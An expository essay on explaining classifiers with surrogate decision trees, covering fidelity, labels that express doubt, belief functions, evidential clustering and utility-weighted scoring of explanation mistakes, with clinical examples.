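# Weighting mistakes by their cost when explaining a classifier, and when an explanation should say "uncertain"

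## Tree explanations, labels that express doubt, and expected utility

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, for example patients into low and high risk. Many classifiers are too complex for a person to follow. A common remedy is a surrogate explanation, which is a simple model fitted to the classifier's outputs that people can read in its place. This model is usually a decision tree, which assigns a label after a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 60 or has blood pressure above 150. Because the tree is simpler than the classifier, their labels will sometimes differ, and some of these differences do more harm than others.

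Suppose a classifier labels patients "low", "high" or, when the data do not determine which, "low or high". A tree that explains this classifier can make three kinds of mistake. In needless doubt, the tree gives "low or high" where the classifier gives "low", and a doctor who relies on the tree orders an unnecessary test. In needless commitment, the tree gives "low" where the classifier gives "low or high", and a useful test is not done. In a contradiction, the tree gives "high" where the classifier gives "low", and the doctor may start a treatment because of it.

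The usual score for a surrogate is fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same label as the model it explains. Fidelity treats every mistake alike. If a classifier labels a hundred patients "low", a tree that labels ten of them "low or high" and a tree that labels ten of them "high" both have a fidelity of 90%. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting the mistakes with a utility function, which measures how satisfied the user is with the tree's label, given the classifier's.

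A recent clinical case shows how little a plain count of mismatches can reveal. Çoban, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation*, trained a model to predict which children will develop a blocked ureter after shock-wave treatment of kidney stones. They then fitted a tree with four levels of questions to the model's predictions. The tree matched the model in 84.4% of cases, and the paper does not break down the mismatches by type. The model flagged ten of the 122 patients from a second hospital. A tree with no questions, which labels every patient "no blockage", would have matched the model on the other 112, or 92%. It would score higher than the fitted tree despite missing every patient the model flagged.

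### A tree as a set of regions

To build a surrogate tree, an analyst runs the classifier on a set of cases, records its labels and fits the tree to those labels, whether or not they are correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the classifier in this set-up a "teacher".

The first question in the tree splits the input space, the set of all possible combinations of measurements, into two parts, and each later question splits one of the resulting parts again. The leaves at the bottom of the tree are the final regions. Each leaf has a single label, and every possible case falls in exactly one leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes the path from the top of the tree to a leaf as a conjunction of conditions, which is the explanation for any case in that leaf.

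One of the trees that Lopes de Souza and colleagues built shows how compact the result can be. Their data had two measurements, x and y, and three groups. The whole explanation takes four lines:

| Conditions | Label |
|---|---|
| y above 4.69 | group 1 |
| y at most 4.69, x at most 3.85 | group 2 |
| y at most 4.69, x above 3.85 and at most 5.09 | group 1, 2 or 3 |
| y at most 4.69, x above 5.09 | group 3 |

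The strip in the third line is a doubt region, a part of the input space where the explanation's label names several classes. The tree's boundaries all run parallel to the axes because each question tests only one measurement. If the classifier's boundary is slanted or curved, such a tree must either approximate it with many small steps or make mistakes along it.

Fidelity can also be measured at a single leaf, where State and colleagues define it as the estimated probability that the original model gives the leaf's label to a case in that region. A tree with good overall fidelity can have leaves that match the model's label little better than a guess would. Small leaves are a related problem because their labels rest on few cases. The "high risk" rule that Çoban and colleagues extracted from their tree comes from a leaf of six patients, half of whom went on to have the blockage.

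One reason to accept mistakes in an explanation is that an exact copy of the model, where one exists, can be far too large to read. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a result by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that any model made of many trees can be turned into one tree with identical outputs, but that tree can be enormous. Even checking whether a given tree is an exact copy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

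More capable tools do not remove the trade-off between accuracy and length. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had GPT-6 Astra write formulas that reproduce 32 stroke-risk models, with access only to the models' predictions. The formulas had a median length of 128 terms and matched the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. An analyst's formula of 42 terms reached 0.959. Tripling the length therefore raised R² by less than 0.02, and a doctor could not keep either formula in mind at the bedside. Trees short enough to remember are still noticeably inaccurate. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* fitted trees with three levels of questions to models of how individual heart-failure patients respond to treatment, in four trials, and the trees agreed with the models in 77.6%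 to 82.3% of cases. Because the trees get roughly one case in five wrong, it matters a great deal which mistakes they make.

### Labels that name several classes

A doubt label names two or more classes and means that the true class is one of them, but which one is unknown. With two classes there is one doubt label, "A or B", and with three classes there are four, made up of the three pairs and "A, B or C".

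A doubt label can be more informative than a refusal to answer. *Set-valued classification* (2021) treats a classifier that may abstain as a special case of one that may return a set of classes. If the candidates are pneumonia, bronchitis and a blood clot in the lung, the label "pneumonia or bronchitis" rules out the clot, which is often what a doctor most needs to know. The label "A or B" is equivalent to abstaining only when there are just two classes.

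A doubt label also differs from an intermediate class. Çoban and colleagues have a rule for "moderate risk" that covers nine patients, a third of whom had the blockage. "Moderate" is a definite claim about how often such patients have the blockage, whereas "low or high" would mean that the evidence does not settle which of the two groups a patient belongs to.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

A doubt label either applies or doesn't, so it can't express degrees of evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory, also known as the theory of belief functions, expresses them with a mass function, which assigns nonnegative weights summing to 1 to sets of classes. The mass on a set is the support for the true class being somewhere in that set, and for nothing more specific. For example, "A or B" can receive weight that isn't divided between A and B.

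Suppose the evidence about a patient gives a mass of 0.55 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.20 to "A or B". The belief in a set is the total mass on that set and on any set inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass on every set that overlaps with it.

- Belief in A: 0.55
- Plausibility of A: 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75
- Belief in B: 0.25
- Plausibility of B: 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45

The plausibility of A is also 1 minus the belief in B, since whatever does not positively support B leaves A open.

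Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, interprets these numbers using a message written in a randomly chosen code. The message decodes to "the class is A" with probability 0.55, "the class is B" with probability 0.25, and "the class is A or B" with probability 0.20, and it gives no other information. Belief in a class is then the probability that the evidence implies that class, and plausibility is the probability that the evidence does not contradict it.

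The two numbers can also be read as bounds on the probability of A, since any value from 0.55 to 0.75 fits the evidence. An ordinary probability has to be a single value, such as 0.65, which divides the 0.20 on "A or B" equally between A and B. But 0.65 would also describe a patient with a mass of 0.65 on A, 0.35 on B and none on "A or B", whose evidence is mixed but leaves no such gap. The mass function distinguishes these two patients, though people disagree about whether the difference should affect decisions.

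If all the mass is on single classes, the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution. Putting all of it on A means the class is certain, while putting all of it on the set of every class means complete ignorance. Some versions of the theory also allow mass on the empty set, for a case that seems to belong to none of the listed classes. *Application of belief functions to medical image segmentation* (2022) illustrates such a case. Lopes de Souza and colleagues exclude it when they build their trees, and this section leaves it out too.

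### How evidential clustering produces the masses

Clustering groups data without labelled examples. Ordinary clustering puts each point in exactly one group, while evidential clustering gives each point a mass function over sets of groups, so a point halfway between groups 1 and 2 can have most of its mass on "1 or 2". Lopes de Souza and colleagues use a tree to explain an evidential clustering instead of a complex classifier.

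Many other methods build on evidential c-means, which Masson and Denœux developed. It starts from a trial centre for each group. Every set of several groups also gets a centre, which is the average of the centres of its groups (Soubeiga and Antoine, 2025, *evclust*). The algorithm gives each point more mass on the sets whose centres are close to it, adjusts the group centres to suit the new masses, and repeats both steps until little changes.

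In one common setting, the mass on a set is proportional to 1 / (kᵅ × d²), where d is the distance from the point to the centre of the set, k is the number of groups in the set, and α sets how heavily the method penalises large sets. Suppose the centres of groups 1 and 2 lie at 0 and 10 on a line, so that the centre of "1 or 2" lies at 5, and suppose α = 1 and there are no outliers. A point at position 2 then gets a mass of 0.78 on group 1, 0.05 on group 2 and 0.17 on "1 or 2". For a point at position 4, the masses are 0.11, 0.05 and 0.85 (they sum to 1.01 because of rounding). The second point is nearer to group 1 than to group 2, but it is nearest to the midpoint, so most of its mass goes to "1 or 2", the set that represents doubt.

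The masses depend partly on the clustering algorithm and its settings, so one should be cautious about reading them as plain facts about the data. In *Soft-ECM*, Soubeiga, Guyet and Antoine (2025) ran evidential c-means on a standard toy set of twelve points, in which points 6 and 7 lie between two groups. The algorithm put most of the mass of both points on doubt. Their own variant, which lets the centre of the doubt set move away from the midpoint, gave most of the mass of point 7 to one group. When they tightened the constraint on that centre, point 6 went to the other group. A tree can therefore reproduce a clustering perfectly and still pass on doubt that another method would not have found.

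The user also decides which doubt labels are possible. The number of sets doubles with each additional group. Three groups have seven non-empty sets, and ten groups have 1,023. The software that Soubeiga and Antoine describe therefore lets the user restrict the masses, for example to single groups and the set of all groups. Lopes de Souza and colleagues used this kind of restriction for the four-line tree above, so its only doubt label is "group 1, 2 or 3".

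### Utility, loss and expected utility

Decision theory describes a choice by listing the available acts, the states that the world might be in, and a number for how desirable each act is in each state. That number is the utility. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is 1 minus the utility, or how far the result falls short of the best possible. In the following table of losses the acts are the labels that one might give to a patient:

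| Label given | Patient is in fact low risk | Patient is in fact high risk |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | 1 |
| high | 1 | 0 |
| low or high | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The expected loss of a label is the average of its losses, weighted by the probability of each state. If the patient has an 80% chance of being low risk, "low" has an expected loss of 0.2, "high" 0.8 and "low or high" 0.3, so "low" is best. At 60% the expected losses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, so "low or high" is best. The best label changes at 70%. With this kind of table, the doubt label is best whenever the probability of the less likely class is greater than the loss for doubt, here 0.3. If that loss were more than 0.5, the doubt label would never be best. Expected utility gives the same ranking, since each utility is 1 minus the loss.

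A user who accepts a number like 0.3 is indifferent between a doubt label and a single label that has a 30% chance of being wrong. Denœux recalls the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern behind this reading. If a person can rank all gambles consistently, and the ranking meets two further conditions, continuity and independence, then there are utilities such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem doesn't fix the zero point or the unit of the utility scale. It also doesn't determine what anyone ought to prefer, so the user has to choose the number for doubt.

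The table needs probabilities, which a mass function does not always supply. For the earlier patient with masses of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, where A is low risk and B is high risk, the probability of high risk lies between 0.25 and 0.45, and so does the expected loss of the label "low". The doubt label, "low or high", has a loss of 0.30, which falls inside that range. A user who assumes the best about the unassigned 0.20 will choose "low", and a user who assumes the worst will choose "low or high". Expected utility alone cannot determine which of them is right. Rules for deciding under ignorance are meant for such cases.

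When a tree explains a classifier, the table has the classifier's label in place of the patient's true condition, because the tree should represent the classifier, including its errors. The classifier's label can itself be "low or high", so the table also needs a third column.

### Doubt in the classifier and doubt in the explanation

When both the classifier and the tree can give doubt labels, it is easy to confuse cases where the classifier is uncertain about the class with cases where it predicts a class but the tree is too coarse to reproduce that prediction.

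Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, study the case where the classifier itself is uncertain. Their classifier adds up the patient's measurements with fixed weights to get a score. It gives one class if the score is above an upper threshold, the other class if it is below a lower threshold, and abstains in between. The explanation of an abstention is the smallest set of measurements whose values keep the score between the thresholds, whatever values the other measurements take. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is 4a + b − 2.5, that a and b both range from 0 to 1, and that the thresholds are −0.6 and 0.6. If a is 0.5, the score can only lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so "a = 0.5" is a complete and exact explanation of the abstention, with no uncertainty of its own.

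If the classifier always names a single class and its boundary is a curve, a tree with two or three questions cannot follow that curve. Near the boundary, the most accurate label for a leaf may be "low or high", even though the classifier never gives that label. Fernandes and Rocha also mention, as future work, that a simple surrogate that abstains could mark "the limits of the surrogate's reliability". They suggest that the places where it abstains might be places where the original model is uncertain. But a simple model abstains near its own boundary, and the complex model may not be uncertain there.

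Trees like those Lopes de Souza and colleagues build can mix the two. In the four-line tree above, the doubt strip is 1.24 units wide. When they set the algorithm to be as cautious as possible, the strip widened to 3 units and reached higher up the y axis. The clustering had not changed, so the extra doubt came from the explanation.

If a leaf reads "low or high" because the classifier was uncertain, the sensible response is to gather more evidence about the patient, perhaps with another test. If it reads that way because the tree could not capture the classifier's output, it is much easier to run the classifier on that patient and look at the label. The leaf does not show which of these applies, and this is the main reason for wanting a tree to express uncertainty only where the classifier is uncertain. The case for letting the tree add some uncertainty of its own is that a reader may have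 only the tree, and a false "low" can then do more damage than an unnecessary "low or high".

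## First view: an explanation should copy the classifier, and caution belongs in the classifier

On the first view, an explanation should be judged only by its fidelity to the classifier. If patients need caution, the developer should build it into the classifier, and the explanation should copy it. Scoring an explanation by the harm its mistakes do requires putting numbers on that harm, and two hospitals may disagree about whether an unnecessary test is a third as bad as a wrong treatment or a tenth as bad. Fidelity requires no such judgment, so any two people who compute it on the same cases get the same result.

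An auditor has another reason to like a score without adjustable weights, because some weights can give a useless explanation a perfect score. If a user gives full marks to every label that includes the classifier's, a tree that asks no questions and labels every patient "low or high" scores 100%, even though it explains nothing. Its fidelity is only the share of patients the classifier labels "low or high". A useless explanation can also have high fidelity, as the kidney-stone example showed, but an auditor can detect this by calculating the score for always giving the most common label, without having to argue about what the user wants.

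Building the tree for fidelity also keeps it from adding doubt of its own. If a leaf holds 100 patients, of whom the classifier labels 60 "low" and 40 "high", the leaf label "low" matches the classifier for 60 patients, "high" matches it for 40, and "low or high" matches it for none. A tree built for fidelity therefore has a doubt label on a leaf only where that label is the classifier's most frequent output. The leaf in this example is labelled "low", which misstates the classifier's output for 40 patients. An easy remedy is to print the leaf's fidelity beside its label, as in "low, in 60% of cases". This gives a doctor more information than "low or high" does, and it doesn't suggest that the evidence about the patient is ambiguous when the tree is merely coarse.

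### Building a tree by counting mistakes

*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020), by Moshkovitz, Dasgupta and colleagues, introduced Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), which applies this view to ordinary clustering. As Lopes de Souza and colleagues describe it, each leaf of the finished tree contains exactly one centre, and every point in the leaf gets the label of that centre's group. A mistake is a point that ends up in a different region from its own centre.

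The algorithm starts with all the points and all the centres in one region. For each measurement, it tries every threshold that leaves at least one centre on each side, and counts as mistakes the points that the split would separate from their centres. It keeps the split with the fewest mistakes, then repeats the process on each side until every region has a single centre. This takes one fewer split than there are centres.

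Six points are enough to illustrate one split. Group A consists of (1, 1), (2, 4) and (6, 1), with its centre at (3, 2). Group B consists of (5, 5), (8, 3) and (8, 7), with its centre at (7, 5). A threshold on x must lie between 3 and 7 to separate the centres, and a threshold on y must lie between 2 and 5. The last column below gives the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its group, the usual measure of clustering quality. Lower is better, and the original clustering has a sum of 34.

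| Question | Points cut off from their centre | Mistakes | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is x at most 4? | (6, 1) | 1 | 41 |
| Is x at most 5.5? | (6, 1) and (5, 5) | 2 | 50 |
| Is x at most 6.5? | (5, 5) | 1 | 43 |
| Is y at most 2.5? | (2, 4) | 1 | 55 |
| Is y at most 3.5? | (2, 4) and (8, 3) | 2 | 76 |
| Is y at most 4.5? | (8, 3) | 1 | 55 |

No question reproduces the clustering exactly. Four of them make one mistake each, so they have the same fidelity, five points out of six. But fidelity only counts mistakes, and these questions differ a good deal in quality. The first moves a point that lay between the groups anyway, while the two questions about y each move a point that was close to its own centre.

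Moshkovitz and colleagues proved that the sum of squared distances under IMM is at most a constant times k² times the best possible sum, where k is the number of groups. A related measure, k-medians, adds up plain distances instead of squared ones. For k-medians, *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a tree with one leaf per group can always keep the total within 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k−1)) times the best possible. That factor is 2 for two groups and about 3.8 for ten, and for large k no method can guarantee much better. For squared distances, the worst-case factor is larger and grows at least in proportion to k. These limits are for the worst possible data. In the six-point example, the best split raises the sum by about a fifth.

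These theorems compare the quality of the tree's groups with the quality of the original groups, so a tree could do well even if it puts many points in different groups than the original does. Such a tree is enough for someone who wants a good, readable clustering, but not for someone who wants to know why a particular patient landed in group B, because the tree describes a different clustering.

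### When a leaf's conditions guarantee the label

A leaf gives a reason such as "this patient is over 60 and has blood pressure above 150, so the label is high". This reason is an abductive explanation if the classifier gives the label "high" to every possible patient who meets the conditions, including patients nobody has seen yet. If the classifier labels even one 61-year-old patient with a pressure of 151 "low", the reason is not an abductive explanation.

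All the leaves of a tree give abductive explanations exactly when the tree matches the classifier everywhere. Lopes de Souza and colleagues prove the harder direction and take the other from earlier work by Amgoud and Ben-Naim. Their proof uses representative explainers as an intermediate step. A tree is representative if every case falls in at least one leaf with the label the classifier gives that case.

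Suppose first that some leaf is not an abductive explanation. Say the leaf is labeled "high" but contains a patient whom the classifier labels "low". Every patient falls in exactly one leaf, so this patient is in no leaf labeled "low". The tree therefore contains no reason for the classifier's output on this patient, which means it is not representative. So every leaf of a representative tree is an abductive explanation.

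For the other half, suppose that every leaf's conditions suffice for its label, and take any patient whom the classifier labels "low". That patient falls in some leaf. If the leaf's label were "high", its conditions would guarantee that the classifier outputs "high", which it doesn't. So the leaf's label is "low". The same argument applies to every other patient, so the tree is representative and the two models always agree.

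The first half depends on the fact that leaves never overlap, whereas rules in a loose collection can. For example, a patient of 65 with a pressure of 110 meets both the rule "over 60, so high" and the rule "pressure below 120, so low". If the classifier labels this patient "low", the second rule covers the patient correctly, so the collection may well be representative even though the first rule is false.

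The theorem concerns the tree as a whole, but sufficiency is a property of each leaf, so a tree with 90% fidelity may still have several leaves whose reasons are sufficient. The theorem also covers every possible case, while fidelity is measured on a sample. If a tree matches the classifier on all 300 randomly drawn patients, one can be 95% confident that it disagrees with the classifier on fewer than about 1% of patients, but it could still disagree on the next one.

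*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes how to get a guaranteed explanation for a single patient without a surrogate, provided the classifier has a suitable form. The procedure starts with all of the patient's measurements and removes them one at a time. After each removal, a solver checks whether the remaining values still force the same label, and the measurement is put back if they don't. After one check per measurement, none of the remaining values can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Researchers have done this for random forests, which take a vote among many trees, by writing the forest as a logical formula. The result is exact, but it covers only patients who share those precise values, such as an age of 61, whereas a leaf covers everyone over 60. It also explains only why this patient got this label, not how the model behaves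 as a whole.

### Classifiers that need no surrogate

If a surrogate is sound only when it copies the classifier exactly, and an exact copy is usually too large to read, then perhaps nobody should make high-stakes decisions with a classifier that needs a surrogate. Cynthia Rudin argued this in 2019, partly on the ground that an approximate surrogate adds another source of error. A readable classifier is its own explanation, so fidelity is not a concern.

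Much depends on how often a readable model is accurate enough. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: for many tasks, many quite different models predict about equally well. If one of them is simple, a developer can choose it without losing accuracy. But according to the same survey, single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks. In several studies, searching for the best possible tree instead of building one step by step, the usual method, improved accuracy by a few percentage points.

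The first view also requires the readable classifier to supply its own caution. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) presents Fast Evidential Rule Learning (FERL), a method designed to be both readable and cautious. It builds a tree whose questions have gradual answers. An ordinary tree classes a patient of 61 as over 60, but FERL puts a band around the threshold, and a patient inside the band belongs partly to each side.

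The algorithm draws repeated random samples from the training data and finds the best cut in each. It uses the median cut as the threshold and sets the width of the band from the spread of the cuts. If the best cut varies widely between samples, the band is wide and more patients fall inside it. The firing strength of a leaf, a number from 0 to 1, is the product of a patient's degrees of membership along the path to that leaf.

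Each leaf then contributes a mass function. A leaf with firing strength φ spreads a total mass of φ over the single classes, in the proportions found among its training cases, and puts the remaining 1 − φ, which represents ignorance, on the set of all classes. Dempster's rule combines these functions by multiplying masses from different leaves, assigning each product to the classes that the leaves' sets have in common, dropping products whose sets share no class, and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. The final label includes every class whose plausibility is at least as high as the greatest belief in any class.

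For example, suppose the only question is age, with a threshold of 60 and a band from 55 to 65. In the younger leaf, 90% of the training cases were low risk, compared with 20% in the older leaf.

| | Patient aged 62 | Patient aged 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Firing strength, younger leaf | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Firing strength, older leaf | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Mass on "low" | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Mass on "high" | 0.49 | 0.70 |
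| Mass on "low or high" | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Plausibility of "low" | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Label | low or high | high |

At age 62, the plausibility of "low" slightly exceeds the belief in "high", so both classes stay. At 64, it is well below that belief, so only "high" remains. The reader can see that the doubt at 62 arises because the patient's age is close to the cutoff.

A patient well outside the band fires one leaf at full strength, which leaves no mass for ignorance. The label is then a plain "high" even if the training cases in that leaf were 55% high risk and 45% low risk. FERL gives a doubt label when a patient is close to a threshold, or when a measurement lies so far outside the range seen in training that firing strengths fall towards zero. An even mix of cases in a leaf doesn't produce a doubt label, though many doctors would think of that situation first.

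### What the built-in caution costs

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested three sizes of FERL on 30 standard datasets with 2 to 11 classes. The figures are averages over the datasets. Each leaf of a tree counts as one rule.

| Method | Rules | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FERL, compact | 6 | 77.8 |
| FERL, medium | 43 | 79.2 |
| FERL, deep | 143 | 83.2 |
| CART, a standard decision tree | 175 | 79.8 |
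| FIGS, a sum of small trees | 28 | 80.6 |
| Logistic regression | none | 81.1 |
| Random forest | none | 86.6 |

Deep FERL beat every other rule-based method, but its lead over logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the measurements, was not statistically significant. The random forest was still 3.4 points ahead. Deep FERL makes about a quarter more errors than the forest, and compact FERL about two thirds more. How deep FERL compares with logistic regression also depends on the shape of the problem. On a dataset whose best boundary is a slanted plane in 20 dimensions, which trees handle badly, deep FERL reached 85.8% and logistic regression 97.7%. On a dataset with two interlocking crescents, deep FERL reached 89.8% and logistic regression 57.1%.

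So the version that a person can read in full loses the most accuracy. A tree with 143 leaves and paths of up to twelve questions can be inspected, but it is too large to hold in mind, and a patient near several thresholds activates several leaves at once. The compact version can fairly be called an explanation, while the deep one is closer to a model that an expert can audit with patience.

Deep FERL gave a single class in 74% of cases, and its labels contained the true class in 92%. The average label had 1.7 classes. Two older families of classifiers that also return sets, the naive credal classifier and credal decision trees, included the true class in at most 82% of cases. A small neural network calibrated to include the true class 90% of the time did so 95% of the time, but with larger sets. On utility-discounted accuracy, which gives partial credit to a two-class label that contains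 the true class, deep FERL scored 0.795 at the u65 level and 0.827 at u80, against 0.79 and 0.80 for the naive credal classifier. Compact FERL gave doubt labels more often than deep FERL but still left out the true class more often, in 13% of cases.

In a side experiment, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez combined all the regions along each path of the tree instead of only the leaves. Dempster's rule assumes that its sources are independent, and these nested regions are not. The average mass on ignorance fell from 23% to 0.07%, and the model named a single class in 99.9% of cases. Its accuracy dropped from 83.2% to 80.6%, but its u65 score rose from 0.795 to 0.807. Judged by u65, a less accurate classifier that almost never gives a doubt label is better than the cautious one.

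The caution was more clearly useful when the data changed. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of one to every measurement in seven of the datasets, and accuracy fell to 50%. They compared two ways of turning the same model's outputs into sets of classes, both calibrated beforehand to contain the true class about 90% of the time. Sets based on the ordinary predicted probabilities barely grew and contained the true class in only 55% of cases. Sets based on FERL's plausibilities grew from an average of 1.35 classes to 4.10 and contained the true class in 77% of cases. A set of four classes isn't much use as a label, but its size shows that something has gone wrong.

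### Explaining why a classifier abstained

If caution belongs in the classifier, users will want to know why the classifier was cautious. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, argues that the answer depends on how the developer added the option to abstain. In attached abstention, the classifier picks a class as usual, and separate code withholds the result if the estimated certainty is below some threshold. In merged abstention, "abstain" is another possible output, and the classifier learns when to use it while it learns the classes. It can learn this without examples labeled "abstain" if the developer sets a loss of, say, 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and 0.2 for abstaining.

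Schuster claims that only merged abstention allows an informative explanation. An attached system's abstention can be explained only by saying that the certainty was too low. A merged system has learned to link input features to the output "abstain", so the tools that show which features led to "husky" can also show which features led to abstention. Schuster cites an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues, who shuffled the labels of all the monkey pictures in a training set so that the classifier could not learn to label them correctly. The classifier learned to abstain on monkeys, and a heat map of the pixels that mattered most for the abstention highlighted typical monkey features.

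A medical text classifier shows the same thing. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) trained a merged classifier on cancer pathology reports. One of its tasks was to name the organ where the cancer began. It abstained on 24% of the reports and was right on 98.8% of the rest, while an ordinary classifier was right on 92.0% of all reports. They then looked for the words behind each decision. When the classifier abstained on breast cancer reports, words beginning with "metast" often counted in favour of abstaining. This makes sense, since a report on a cancer that has spread discusses several organs. A hospital can act on that explanation, for instance by sending all such reports to a specialist.

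There are two reasons to doubt that merging makes the difference. First, under Chow's rule, which Schuster cites, if abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the best policy is to abstain whenever the most likely class has a probability below 0.8. An attached threshold of 0.8 does the same. If the merged and attached systems both estimate the probabilities well, they abstain on the same cases, and a good explanation of why a case is hard applies to both. Second, exact explanations of attached abstention already exist. Fernandes and Rocha studied a two-threshold classifier that abstains in what Schuster would call an attached way, and they could explain its abstentions exactly because its score is so simple. Schuster does allow that one can piece together an indirect explanation when the underlying classifier is explainable, and whether it is explainable seems to account for most of the difference.

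Merging also doesn't remove the need for a surrogate. Dhaubhadel and colleagues found the informative words with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single case. Their explanation was therefore still an approximation, even though the uncertainty it explained came from the classifier itself.

### If the tree has to be small

The obvious objection to the first view is that a small tree can't match a complex model everywhere, so somebody has to choose which mistakes remain. Telling people to use a readable classifier instead doesn't help a hospital that has already bought a complex one, or an auditor who can only query a classifier and see its answers.

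One reply is to explain only some cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models, which apply a short list of rules in one part of the input space and pass all other cases to a complex model. The rule list is the classifier in its part of the space, so its explanations are exact, and the developer reports what share of cases it handles. The remaining patients get a label and no explanation. This is honest, but those patients are likely to include the difficult cases, for which a doctor most wants a reason.

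Another reply is to require exact agreement with the classifier only where it matters. The survey mentions work by Akkerman and colleagues (2026), who shrank large collections of decision trees while keeping the outputs identical on typical inputs where the original model was confident, though the smaller model may differ on other inputs. This is a sensible compromise, but anyone who adopts it can no longer claim to need no preferences, because they have judged that mistakes on unusual or doubtful inputs matter less.

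Fidelity also rests on a judgement about how bad each mistake is. It counts every mismatch equally, so its utility function gives 1 to an exact match and 0 to everything else. A doctor who adopts it implicitly accepts that an unnecessary test is exactly as bad as a wrong treatment, though few doctors would say so if asked.

A defender of this view could keep fidelity as the main score and use the severity of mistakes only to choose between trees that tie. In the six-point example, this would rule out the two questions about y. But if one tree contradicted the classifier on ten patients and another gave a needless "uncertain" on eleven, the defender would still have to recommend the first.

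## Second view: mistakes should be weighted by what they cost the user

Suppose a classifier labels a hundred patients "low". One tree contradicts it on ten of them, another labels eleven of them "low or high", and both match the classifier on the rest. Fidelity ranks the first tree higher, but most doctors would rather order eleven unnecessary tests than start ten wrong treatments. Lopes de Souza and colleagues also average over cases, but they give some labels partial credit, and the user decides how much. If "low or high" earns half credit here, the first tree scores 0.90 and the second scores 0.945.

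The two hospitals disagree about the cost of an unnecessary test, so one gives the doubt label a credit of 0.67 and the other 0.90. Both still prefer the tree with the doubt labels, as does anyone whose credit for needless doubt is above one eleventh. The exact credit matters only when two trees have close scores.

### What the utility function has to satisfy

A utility function, as Lopes de Souza and colleagues define it, takes the tree's label and the classifier's label, in that order, and returns a number from 0 to 1 for the user's satisfaction. It has to meet two conditions:

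- If the two labels are identical, the utility is 1.
- If they have no class in common, the utility is 0.

The user can set all the other utilities, so the score can reflect how severe each mistake is. If the classifier predicts A, giving the label "A or B" a utility of 0 makes it as bad as B, and giving it a utility of 1 makes it as good as A.

The two conditions fix the ends of the scale, so giving needless doubt a utility of 0.5 makes it as good as a 50% chance of an exact match and a 50% chance of a contradiction. The second condition's drawback is that it makes every contradiction equally bad, whichever classes are involved. Lopes de Souza and colleagues list relaxing this condition as future work.

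The order of the labels matters because a user may well mind needless commitment more than needless doubt, or the reverse. With two classes, the conditions leave the user four numbers to choose. With three classes, there are seven possible labels and thirty numbers to choose. Few people could choose that many consistently, so in practice the method needs a formula.

### Leaving out a class and adding one

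The formula is based on two ways a tree's label can be wrong. The tree can leave out a class that the classifier allows, which Lopes de Souza and colleagues call insufficient coverage, or add a class that the classifier excludes, which they call excessive coverage.

| Tree's label | Classifier's label | Classes left out | Classes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | none | B |
| A | A or B | B | none |
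| B | A | A | B |
| A or B | B or C | C | A |

The first two rows show needless doubt and needless commitment. The third row, a contradiction, combines both errors. So does the fourth, which can occur only with three or more classes, but there both labels still include B as a possibility.

A tree is not cautious enough if it leaves out classes and too cautious if it adds them. The caution weight λ specifies which of these errors the user will tolerate. Let T be the tree's label and C the classifier's, with |T| and |C| classes respectively.

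- For λ above 0, the utility is (|C| / |T|)^(1/λ) if T includes every class in C, and 0 otherwise.
- For λ below 0, the utility is (|T| / |C|)^(1/|λ|) if C includes every class in T, and 0 otherwise.

In the original formula, the ratio is the number of classes the labels share divided by the number that appear in either. This gives the same value whenever one label contains the other. The special cases at 0 and at plus and minus infinity are the limits of these formulas. At 0, only an exact match gets any credit. At plus infinity, any label that includes all the classes in the classifier's label gets full credit, and at minus infinity, any label that includes only classes from the classifier's label gets full credit.

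For two classes, the whole family fits in a small table:

| Tree's label | Classifier's label | λ = −∞ | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A | A or B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credit changes smoothly between these columns. Needless doubt receives 0.25 at λ = 0.5 and 0.71 at λ = 2. Wider labels receive less. For example, "A, B or C" in place of A receives 0.33 at λ = 1 and 0.58 at λ = 2.

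The positive half of the scale has precedents. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) lists several functions that score a set of classes by its size, provided the set contains the true class. Precision is 1 divided by the number of classes in the set, which is the λ = 1 formula for a classifier that names a single class. Recall gives full credit to any set that contains the true class, as the limit at plus infinity does. These functions compare a prediction with the truth, which is always one class, so needless commitment can't occur and no negative half is needed.

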